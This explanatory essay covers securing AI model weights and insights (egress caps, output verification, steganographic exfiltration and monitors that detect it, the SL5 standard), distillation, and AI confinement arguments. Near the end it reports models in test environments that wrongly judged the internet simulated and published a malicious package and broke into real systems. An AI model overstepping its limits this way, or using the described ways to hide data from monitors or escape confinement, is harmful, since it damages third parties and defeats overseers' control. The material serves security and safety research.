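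Another objection, from a reader of O'Brien's original announcement, is that a capable model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general science, especially if the user describes the goal without naming the forbidden thing. Preventing that would mean removing ordinary chemistry and physics, or weakening the model's reasoning. The objection is strongest for ideas and weakest for facts that people learned only by experiment, such as how a particular virus behaves. It will also become stronger as models reason better, and tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 2025 can't settle it.

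### Databases for vetted users

The failure in the open-book test can be useful when a model stays on the provider's computers. The 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could train one filtered model for all users, keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. When a vaccine researcher asked a question, the system would add the relevant papers to the context, and the model would answer almost as well as if it had been trained on them.

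Localisation can also serve the same researcher. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run can produce two models, one with the reserved part intact and one without it. The full version may be more capable in the subject, because there is some evidence that material learned during the original training works better than material added later. A database is easier to manage, because the provider can correct an entry, record who consulted it or close one person's account without changing the model. With two models, the provider has to guard a complete set of weights that contains the dangerous knowledge.

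Both arrangements depend on checking who the users are, and neither controls what they do with the answers. A vetted researcher can photograph a page from the database and give the photo to an open-weight model at home. The provider's records may show who opened the page, as TSMC's could, but they will not show that the researcher photographed it.

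## What does this mean for protecting model weights and the knowledge behind them?

AI companies have to protect both their models' weights and the algorithmic insights behind them, meaning the methods and findings that make a model cheaper to train or more capable. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, far too much to steal by photographing a screen, but an important idea may fit on a few pages and be easy to photograph.

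### How long a terabyte takes to leak

The time a theft takes depends on the size of the secret and on how fast the thief can move it:

time = size ÷ rate

The table applies this to a one-terabyte model (10¹² bytes) and to a 20-kilobyte description of an insight. The rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| Route | Assumed rate | One-terabyte model | 20-kilobyte insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of text on a screen | 5 kilobytes a photograph | 200 million photographs | 4 photographs |
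| Video of a screen that flashes coded pictures | 100 kilobytes a second | About 116 days | 0.2 seconds |
| Radio or sound emanations | 1,000 bits a second | About 254 years | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Five kilobytes is about 5,000 characters, or a full page of text. At ten seconds per photograph, one person would need 63 years without stopping to take 200 million photographs. The video route assumes the camera captures the equivalent of twenty such pages every second. Sending a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) through the emanation at 1,000 bits per second would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 254 years.

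Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They consider it impractical to steal a full set of weights through emanations, but think a few lines of code or a diagram may be enough to convey a valuable insight, so insights lack what they call a natural "size defense".

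A thief can shorten these times. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat less accurate but a quarter of the size, which cuts 116 days to 29. Using four screens and four cameras would cut that to about a week. Slow transfer protects small models much less. A model with 0.8 billion weights, the size of the document reader that runs on a laptop, takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, and the video route would carry it in under four and a half hours.

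The size of model weights does not protect them if a thief has a fast way to copy them. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and a network connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that much in about 13 minutes. Size helps only if the owner closes fast routes like these and leaves the thief only slow ones.

### Capping what leaves

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave the computers that hold a model. The owner can enforce it with a simple device on the cable out of the building, and the device keeps working even if an attacker controls every computer inside. It only counts bytes, so it doesn't have to recognise stolen data.

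Let W be the size of the weights, C the daily cap, and f the fraction of the outgoing data that the attacker can use. Then:

days needed = W ÷ (f × C)

If a model takes up one terabyte and outgoing data is capped at 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker who uses the whole cap needs 100 days to steal it, or 1,000 days if they can use only a tenth. The delay gives the owner time to notice the theft, and the model may be out of date before the last piece arrives. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights.

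The main objection to capping outgoing data is that a popular service has to send out a lot of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, or 250 billion tokens at four bytes each. The cap can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, so an attacker who took over all of that traffic could copy out the model in about a day.

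Customers would immediately notice if an attacker replaced every answer with stolen data. A careful attacker would instead hide the data in answers that still read normally, a technique called steganography, though each answer would then carry less stolen data. Even a tenth of the traffic would be enough to steal the model in ten days.

### Compressing the honest traffic

One response is to compress the normal output so that the owner can lower the cap on it. Most words in an answer are fairly predictable, and a smaller model whose theft would matter less can predict them.

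The owner runs one copy of the small model beside the large model and another copy outside the protected computers. As the large model writes, the inside copy predicts each next token. The system sends out only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outside copy uses it to rebuild the full answer for the customer. If the small model gave the correct token a probability p, an efficient code needs about

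−log₂ p bits

to identify it. A token with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, one with a probability of a half costs 1 bit, and a surprising one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10 bits.

If the average is 1 bit a token, the 250 billion daily tokens take up about 31 gigabytes instead of 1,000, and an attacker who used all of that would need 32 days. At 0.1 bits a token, the attacker would need about 320 days. How close a real service could get to these figures depends on how well the small model imitates the large one. The owner can help by training the large model to give shorter and more predictable answers, though this would reduce their quality somewhat.

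Customers' prompts don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards, and model reasoning that the company doesn't show doesn't count either. The method suits text best because a service that also generates pictures or video sends far more data.

### Checking that the answer came from the model

Another reply is to reduce f, the fraction of the traffic that can carry stolen data. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then makes a partly random choice. The randomness comes from a number called the seed. In one common method, the software uses the seed to generate a noise value for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

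chosen token = the token i with the largest value of (scoreᵢ ÷ T + noiseᵢ)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat this calculation to find which token an honest server should have chosen.

A hijacked server might write "big" to send a 1 and "large" to send a 0, and an accomplice posing as a customer could read off the bits. Rinberg and colleagues propose keeping a tamper-evident log of every prompt, answer and seed, and having a separate, trusted server recheck a random sample. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the trusted server will check. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the model can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of one token at a time.

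The two servers can produce different outputs even when both run the model as they should. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Busy processors add numbers in different orders, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is output. In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens were close enough for that to happen.

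An attacker can hide data in these near-ties. If the checker would accept n different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice there can carry at most log₂ n bits. One acceptable token carries nothing, and two carry 1 bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average limit is

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits a token.

A free choice among 150,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits. Rinberg and colleagues treat the 2% calculation as a simplification because an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties.

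The researchers also measured the limit using 500 real chat prompts and four open-weight models. On Qwen3-30B, the largest, their checks left less than 0.5% of the capacity available to an attacker. That slows theft by a factor of more than 200, so the one-day theft in their example would take over 200 days. These figures assume that the attacker hasn't also taken over the checking server or found another way to send data out, such as encoding it in the timing of the answers.

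### Too many false alarms

The checks are useful only if the alarms are reliable. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the service checks all 250 billion tokens a day, even the 0.01% rate would produce 25 million wrongly flagged tokens a day. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm.

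Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the checker labels dangerous. They used streams of 250 answers from four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the rule raised an alarm on every honest stream and on none of the streams with hidden data. The attacker used only tokens to which the model gave a high probability, and the checker never labelled these dangerous. Honest sampling occasionally produced an unlikely token that the checking server didn't reproduce.

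Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor updates it:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a chosen kind, such as one where the leading tokens were not close, and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how much each answer changes the evidence. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8. If honest answers contain mismatches exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't raise the evidence on average.

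The real monitor averages seven versions of this calculation, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. That guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and equipment remain similar to those used to set q, so the company has to recalibrate when any of these changes.

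The monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch, because they could work out where the near-ties were and hide data only there. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught all the streams that leaked 0.026 bits a token, typically after 85 answers. With Qwen3-30B, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits a token, because honest answers from that model contain more unexplained mismatches, which make an attacker's mismatches harder to spot.

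At 0.030 bits a token, a service that writes 250 billion tokens a day would leak just under a gigabyte a day, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take almost three years. A 20-kilobyte insight is 160,000 bits, which would take about 5.3 million tokens to leak. One hijacked server writing 1,000 tokens a second could leak it in an hour and a half.

The experiment doesn't show that such a long message would go unnoticed. Its honest answers averaged about 280 tokens, so 250 answers of that length could carry only about 2,100 bits at that rate. That is roughly 1% of the insight, but enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. The method can greatly slow the theft of weights, but it protects passwords, keys and customers' private prompts much less.

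### The SL5 standard

An owner can also avoid the problem of popular services by not serving the public from the most protected computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how that might work. SL5 means Security Level 5, the highest of five levels RAND defined in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, even if the operation had a thousand skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars.

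The SL5 Task Force published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project inside a non-profit organisation, with participants from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The web version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated in June and has 43 controls. It concentrates on the buildings, hardware and staff that a company would have to plan years ahead to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

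Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose models do most of its AI research and are therefore worth more in internal use than as a product. The company's SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails.

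Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. This would make it hard to train one model across several sites, which normally exchange huge amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day by courier, but call the idea speculative and the whole question open.

The standard also covers emanations that can reveal what is on a screen. It requires shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. Rooms where people can access protected information must have radio shielding and filtered power. The SL5 Task Force also bans windows in those rooms, unless a safety code requires them, and asks for soundproofing against eavesdroppers. Few commercial data centres are built like this. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards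 rarely recommend enough protection against emanations for unclassified sites.

The draft has gaps on the input side. A sealed network still needs training data and software from outside, and any of it could contain text or images designed to make a model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all incoming data in a separate area until automated filters and human reviewers have checked it. They acknowledge that no known filter is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker, and that success may depend on a research breakthrough.

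Government bodies have started to take an interest in such standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for level 3 on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centres.

### Ideas small enough to overhear

A bandwidth cap cannot protect an idea that someone can explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly to include new model designs, ways of choosing training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen training method in every later model they build, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

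The method is worth less to a thief who lacks the computers, data or engineers to use it, though such a thief could sell it. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find them independently.

The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025 and compiled a list of 44 ways to steal insights. Most of these can also be used to steal weights. Six were new, including watching a screen over someone's shoulder, planting a microphone in a meeting room, and drawing a researcher into a friendly technical conversation. The experts worried most about people. An employee may give away a secret at a conference without realising it is one, and former employees take what they know with them.

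Looking at screens is also easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers posing as intruders tried to read sensitive information in the offices of 46 companies across eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

A company's own AI tools can leak insights too. A coding assistant may have access to all of a company's code, including projects that its user isn't allowed to see. If it suggests a few lines from one of those projects, it has bypassed the company's access rules. The assistant therefore needs its own input control that limits its context to material the user is allowed to read. This limit is much easier to enforce when the assistant finds the code through a search than when the model learned it in training.

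### Protection at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the measures a company would probably need to protect itself against increasingly strong attackers. Each level of protection includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists mainly the measures that relate to screens, conversations and AI tools.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Keep internal test models off the public internet; have staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
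| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Share sensitive research only with those who need it; train staff to expect spies; review any use of insights as training data |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Divide research into formal compartments; use only company computers; restrict screenshots, printing and copying; block the view through windows |
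| 4 | 100 professionals with a year and up to $10 million | Keep phones and wearables out of secure areas; search people as they leave; use soundproof rooms and radio shielding; ban AI coding assistants run by outside companies |
| 5 | 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion | Build rooms to the standard for top-secret papers; ban remote work on insights; restrict travel; possibly house staff on site |

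Compartments are the main defence from level 2 up. If the people who design a model and the people who prepare its training data don't know each other's methods, neither group can give away the whole recipe. At level 2, managers share less as a matter of habit. Level 3 adds written lists of who may see what, which computers enforce. At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and at level 5 nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

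Level 3 should stop most insiders, but blocking screenshots doesn't stop someone from photographing the monitor with a phone, as TSMC found. The level's rule against personal devices only keeps them off the company's networks, so employees can still bring phones into the room. Level 4 is the first to require that phones stay outside, and it also limits remote work to approved offices. A company worried about employees with cameras may therefore want to adopt those two measures early, at least for its most valuable projects, though the guards at the door would still have to recognise camera glasses.

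Some level 4 measures help trace a leak after it happens. The company can give each person or team a slightly different version of a document, for example by changing one setting in a training recipe. The change is part of the content, so it survives a photograph, unlike a hidden tag in a file. It may not survive if the thief has a model summarise the document and leave out the details.

All this makes research harder. Scientists make progress partly by talking to colleagues in other teams, and compartments prevent that. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. Those with a background in intelligence mostly thought these measures essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a level, but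 they point out that a company may need government help to reach the top two levels and can't build the rooms or vet the staff at short notice.

### Learning from a model's answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights or learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student until it gives similar ones. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces

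error = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The error is zero if the student would have predicted every token with certainty.

AI companies routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, because small models are cheaper to run. A competitor can do the same with answers from a public service. It doesn't need access to the computers running the larger model, because the service sells the answers. In Lampson's terms, the answers travel through a legitimate channel.

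The amount of data is small. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes. That is 1/250 of the size of a one-terabyte model, and 0.4% of one day's output for the service that generates 250 billion tokens a day. A competitor could spread the questions over several months and many accounts.

Egress limits don't prevent distillation, because they have to leave room for customers' answers. Checking that the output came from the model doesn't help either, because all of it did. Blocking copy and paste wouldn't stop a competitor, who could take screenshots instead.

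The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it learns only from the questions its developer thought to ask. Recovering the weights from a model's answers is a separate and much harder attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have extracted one component of some OpenAI models through ordinary access, but that experts disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go.

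It is harder to judge how much distillation helps a competitor. The Chinese company DeepSeek built models in 2024 and 2025 that rivalled leading American ones on several tests, using about a tenth of the computing power or less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to new algorithms and techniques, including distillation from reasoning models. They don't estimate how much distillation contributed, so it's unclear from this case how well DeepSeek would have done without it.

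DeepSeek's spending suggests that distillation doesn't remove the need for large amounts of computing power. The company reported that the computing for one model's final training run cost $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that it had invested about $1.6 billion in servers in total. Distillation also requires a capable model to start from and engineers who can run the training. But a competitor that already has all of these can use distillation to avoid much of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

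A provider can make its model's outputs less useful for distillation, which means training another model on them, by hiding the written reasoning and the probabilities behind each token. This also leaves customers with less information for checking an answer. The SL5 standard treats a model's outputs as assets to protect because an adversary could use them for distillation. A company can protect the outputs of a model that only its own researchers use, but if it sells access to a model, it has to give customers the answers.

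## Can a confined AI be kept ignorant of the outside world?

Boxing protects the outside world from a model, using barriers similar to the bandwidth caps and shielded rooms that guard models against theft. Some versions of boxing would also keep the model ignorant of the outside world.

### The leakproof argument

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a talk about creating AI inside a "leakproof" simulated world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, lists four rules: build AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slowly. (In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets people leave the simulation they live in.) When Chalmers published the full argument in 2010, "no external input" had become "minimize input". The argument shows why the stricter rule was out of reach:

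1. An AI system is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on us. At the very least someone has to observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has leaked out.
2. The people who observe the system can also release it, for example by connecting it to the internet. Many of its benefits may depend on their doing so.
3. A superintelligence that understands people could find a way to make them release it. It might offer to cure diseases. It would not even need to talk to them, because a system that had read human texts could predict how observers would react to its behaviour.
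4. Its keepers therefore have to stop information about people from leaking in, as well as stopping the system from getting out.
5. They cannot stop all of it. They designed the simulated world, and its design allows some inferences about them.
6. Even in a world with no such clues, a superintelligence could consider the bare possibility that someone had designed it, and plan for that.

Chalmers used "superintelligence" to mean a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He concluded that such a system cannot be perfectly confined and would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

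The argument depends mostly on the claim about persuasion, and there is little evidence for that claim. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) cites informal experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The paper treats the results as a reason to think people are a weak point. But those players could hold a conversation, and a system has far less opportunity to persuade an observer who sees only a single "yes" or "no".

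The claim about design is also too weak to support the conclusion. A simulated world may reveal something about its makers without revealing enough for the AI to manipulate them. The argument gives good reason to think that nobody could guarantee a superintelligence's confinement, but it doesn't establish that escape is nearly certain.

A system kept completely ignorant of the outside world would also be unable to help with any real-world problem, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. To ask it for a malaria drug, for example, its keepers would have to describe the parasite and the human body.

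*On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement successfully. It also discusses a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no checker can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T that is harmless in itself, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes, so a checker that could always detect harm could also tell whether T finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in general.

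This proof rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but not one that works for a particular system. It is about predicting harm, so it doesn't settle how ignorant a system can be.

### What partial confinement can do

Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds. He thought the prospects were better for early systems, at or somewhat above human level. Keepers who avoided red pills and communication could reasonably expect to watch such systems, at least initially, without giving them any control over our world. He considered this almost certainly safer than giving a new AI a physical body. Keepers could leave a system in isolation if it turned out badly, or allow it limited communication if it turned out well, and later give it access to the physical world and to its own code.

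One of Chalmers's examples shows how a simulated world's design can reveal that it has makers. Simulating a world down to the physics of every brain would take enormous computing power. Giving the world simple physics and running its inhabitants' minds as separate programs, as video games do, needs less. But inhabitants who studied their own bodies would then find no brain that explained their behaviour. Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and matter are separate. They might also start to wonder who had designed their world that way.

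Roman Yampolskiy analysed AI confinement as a version of Lampson's problem and argued that people should never release a confined system, even if they had reason to think it benign. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers said he was not sure he agreed. He thought someone would probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

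In his reply, Chalmers also thought that the greatest risk of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. Superintelligent beings might leave millions of simulations running overnight and collect only statistics at the end, and he thought these would pose little danger to them. The same would apply to a human keeper who read one summary figure a day, though the keeper would also learn much less about whether the system was safe.

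### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues agree that confinement is not a long-term solution, but they want to use it to test systems that do not yet have reliable values. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), defines containment as preventing a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and keeping observations of it trustworthy during tests. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) The need for trustworthy observations is another reason to keep a system ignorant of the outside world, since a system that knows when it is being tested can behave well until the test ends.

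The 2017 guidelines grade containment by how far researchers can trust it and how much inconvenience they would accept.

| Grade | Intended for | General measures | Measures to keep the system ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Projects that don't expect to reach human level and want simple, convenient tools | Firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes | Withhold sensitive material, perhaps with the help of a content filter |
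| Medium | Projects that may reach human level and will accept modest costs | Independent live supervision, tested with drills; specialised hardware | Stop the system from building up information about its researchers between runs; let it deal only with a virtual world or narrow task containing few clues |
| Heavy | Superintelligence, at very high cost | A few yes-or-no answers; computing on data that stays encrypted; a very inaccessible data centre | Put all the system's computation inside a virtual world, with a proof that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours |

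Heavy containment is the only grade meant to answer Chalmers. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry at most 10 bits, enough to pick one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. They could identify which of a thousand candidate designs to build, but they couldn't convey a persuasive speech. A team under these restrictions would fall behind its competitors, so Babcock and colleagues doubt that developers would adopt them. They also warn that nobody may be able to prove that a virtual world reveals nothing important.

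Their example of medium containment is DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. It learned from a narrow, well-defined task and had no contact with the rest of the world, but it was useful only for games.

### Do developers control everything a system learns?

Many kinds of information might help a confined system escape. Babcock and colleagues list personal details about the researchers, books on psychology or salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware and software that hold the system. A cleverer system could learn about people from novels and about its surroundings from physics. A system that can run experiments might learn such things without any books.

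Security engineers usually distrust defences that depend on attackers not knowing how they work. The guidelines argue that confinement is different, because researchers control all the information the confined system learns from. Someone attacking a public website, by contrast, can look up how its software works.

A program that plays Atari games could plausibly be kept ignorant of the outside world. But the developer of a modern language model chooses which web pages to use for training without knowing everything they contain, because nobody reads them all. Suppose 1% of a collection of 400 million documents describe computer security or the testing of AI systems, and a filter catches 98% of those. The filter would still miss 80,000 documents.

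The larger problem is that a filter cannot remove information about people from the training data. Filtering can withhold much of what a model would otherwise learn about virology, because most web pages are about something else. But people wrote nearly all of those pages for other people, so a model that learns language from the pages also learns how people argue, what they fear and what flatters them. On Chalmers's account, a system with this material already has what it needs to model its observers.

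Narrower secrets are easier to keep. A developer can avoid telling a model who supervises it this week or what would trigger an automatic shutdown. Babcock and colleagues suggest internal barriers that would prevent a system from learning which of these shutdown triggers, or "tripwires", exist. But published research can reveal such secrets to later models. For instance, Anthropic has released the full record of a test that went wrong in 2026 so that others can study it. Unless developers remove that record from future training data, later models may learn from it what such tests look like.

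Live sensors weaken the claim further. The keepers decide where to put a camera, but they can't control everything that passes in front of it. A camera in a laboratory may pick up a name badge, a wall calendar or a delivery label. A screenshot often includes a clock and the user's name. A microphone records conversations in the corridor and may also pick up the hum of the mains electricity, which has a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America.

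Checking camera and microphone data before a confined AI receives it would take a lot of work. One camera that takes a picture every second produces 86,400 pictures a day, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need 120 hours to check them. Software could do it faster, but it would have to recognise every clue about the outside world that the AI might use, and the AI may be better at spotting clues than the software.

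### Learning values means learning about people

Keeping a system ignorant of people also conflicts with teaching it what they want. Value learning, in which a system learns what people value and then promotes it, requires information about the preferences people state and the ones their choices reveal. Babcock and colleagues point out that the same information would help a system manipulate people.

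A system meant to protect families has to learn how much parents will give up for their children, and it could use the same fact to choose what to threaten. The guidelines express some hope that researchers could find preference data that is sufficient for learning values but not for manipulation. General facts, such as that patients want less pain, are probably less useful to a manipulator than personal ones, such as that a particular supervisor has a sick daughter. Withholding the personal facts would do little harm to value learning.

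Babcock and colleagues nevertheless expect value learning to make this kind of secrecy less effective, and conclude that keepers would need stronger measures of other kinds. The conflict also affects Chalmers's plan to confirm that a system was benign before telling it about us, because a system that knows nothing about people cannot show that it would treat them well.

### How much can a little data reveal?

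Limiting clues about the outside world helps only if an AI needs many of them. In a 2008 short story, Yudkowsky challenged the assumption that it does. Rational Animations later adapted the story into a cartoon, *That Alien Message* (2024).

In the story, humanity stands in for the confined AI. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one each second as seen from Earth, in a pattern that is clearly a signal. After about a month and a half, people have received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than most phone photographs. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From them, scientists work out the physics of another universe, one with five dimensions, and later the psychology of the beings who live there and are running our universe as a simulation. People pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and take over.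 They have had half a billion years to plan, but only about three days have passed for the aliens.

The story's serious claim is about the limits on inference. One bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, and identifying one person out of 8 billion takes

log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 33 bits.

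A photograph contains millions of bits. Many are redundant, but the rest could in principle support far more inferences than people usually draw. Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

A reasoner could consider general relativity without having evidence for it. For an apple near the ground, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a billionth of a metre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The reasoner could not tell from the video which theory was right, so it would have to favour general relativity for some other reason, such as its mathematical simplicity. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The reasoner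 could learn very little from an apple's fall about the character of the person filming it.

Babcock and colleagues contrasted this with the view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. They did not think existing theory could settle the practical question. They were also unsure whether to trust people's intuitions about what a system could learn from a body of text.

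Evidence from today's models gives each side some support. The models learn from trillions of words, far more than any child hears, which fits George's view that building up knowledge from nothing takes a great deal of observation. But a trained model can infer a lot from a single picture. In the geolocation tests, leading models, given a rough hint, placed about half of the photographs to within a kilometre. They can do this because they have already learned what road markings and plants look like in different countries.

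For a system that already has this background, a few clues can be enough. Identifying which of 1,000 equally likely laboratories is running it takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information. If the laboratories were spread evenly over 24 time zones, a clock in a screenshot would provide up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, provided the system also had the current time in a known time zone. The frequency of the mains hum could provide up to one more bit. A logo on a coffee cup might provide all ten. Minimising clues therefore works best for a system that has learned little about the world, which isn't true of any widely used language model.

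### A circuit that became a radio

Hardware can also pick up information through parts that nobody intended as sensors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. The algorithm connected real transistors in many different ways, tested each circuit, kept the ones that scored best and made random changes to them. One of the resulting circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and used those instead of generating its own signal.

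Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) reports that nobody had given the circuit an antenna, but exhaustive tests showed that a long track on the circuit board had served as one. Bird suspected that a single mutation had made the circuit sensitive to radio.

FoAM's *adaptive machines* explains why this was possible. The circuits developed in a real environment, their parts responded to many kinds of stimulus, and the experimenters had not restricted each part to a fixed role. The researchers knew of only one earlier device whose sensors had developed in a similar way, an electrochemical "ear" built by the cybernetician Gordon Pask. They argued that a simulation could not have produced such a sensor. In this case, a simulated circuit would contain no stray radio waves unless a programmer had put them in.

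The experiment shows that a list of installed sensors can miss some input channels. It does not show that a reasoning system could turn its own computer into a radio. The circuit came from a search that rewired physical parts and kept whatever scored well, not from knowledge of radio or a plan. A language model usually runs on finished chips, whose designers work hard to make each part do one job and ignore interference. The circuit also used the radio waves only as a source of oscillation, and nothing suggests that it extracted a message from them.

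Babcock and colleagues mentioned speculation that an AI might use ordinary components as radios, but they were more worried about common software faults. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had suffered a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

### Models told that the internet was a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its models had reached the internet during supposedly sealed tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. A later search found a fourth incident.

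In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 had come close to recognising the truth early on. It wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model's training data end at some date, so a correct later date can look like a mistake or part of a simulation. In this case, the model's ignorance of the outside world contributed to the harm.

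Anthropic later tested how well the model could interpret the evidence. Investigators showed the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It called the evidence part of the simulation after 72% and did not address the question after the rest.

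An internal research model made a similar mistake after a much longer investigation. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real and found genuine security certificates, but still concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into another organisation's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

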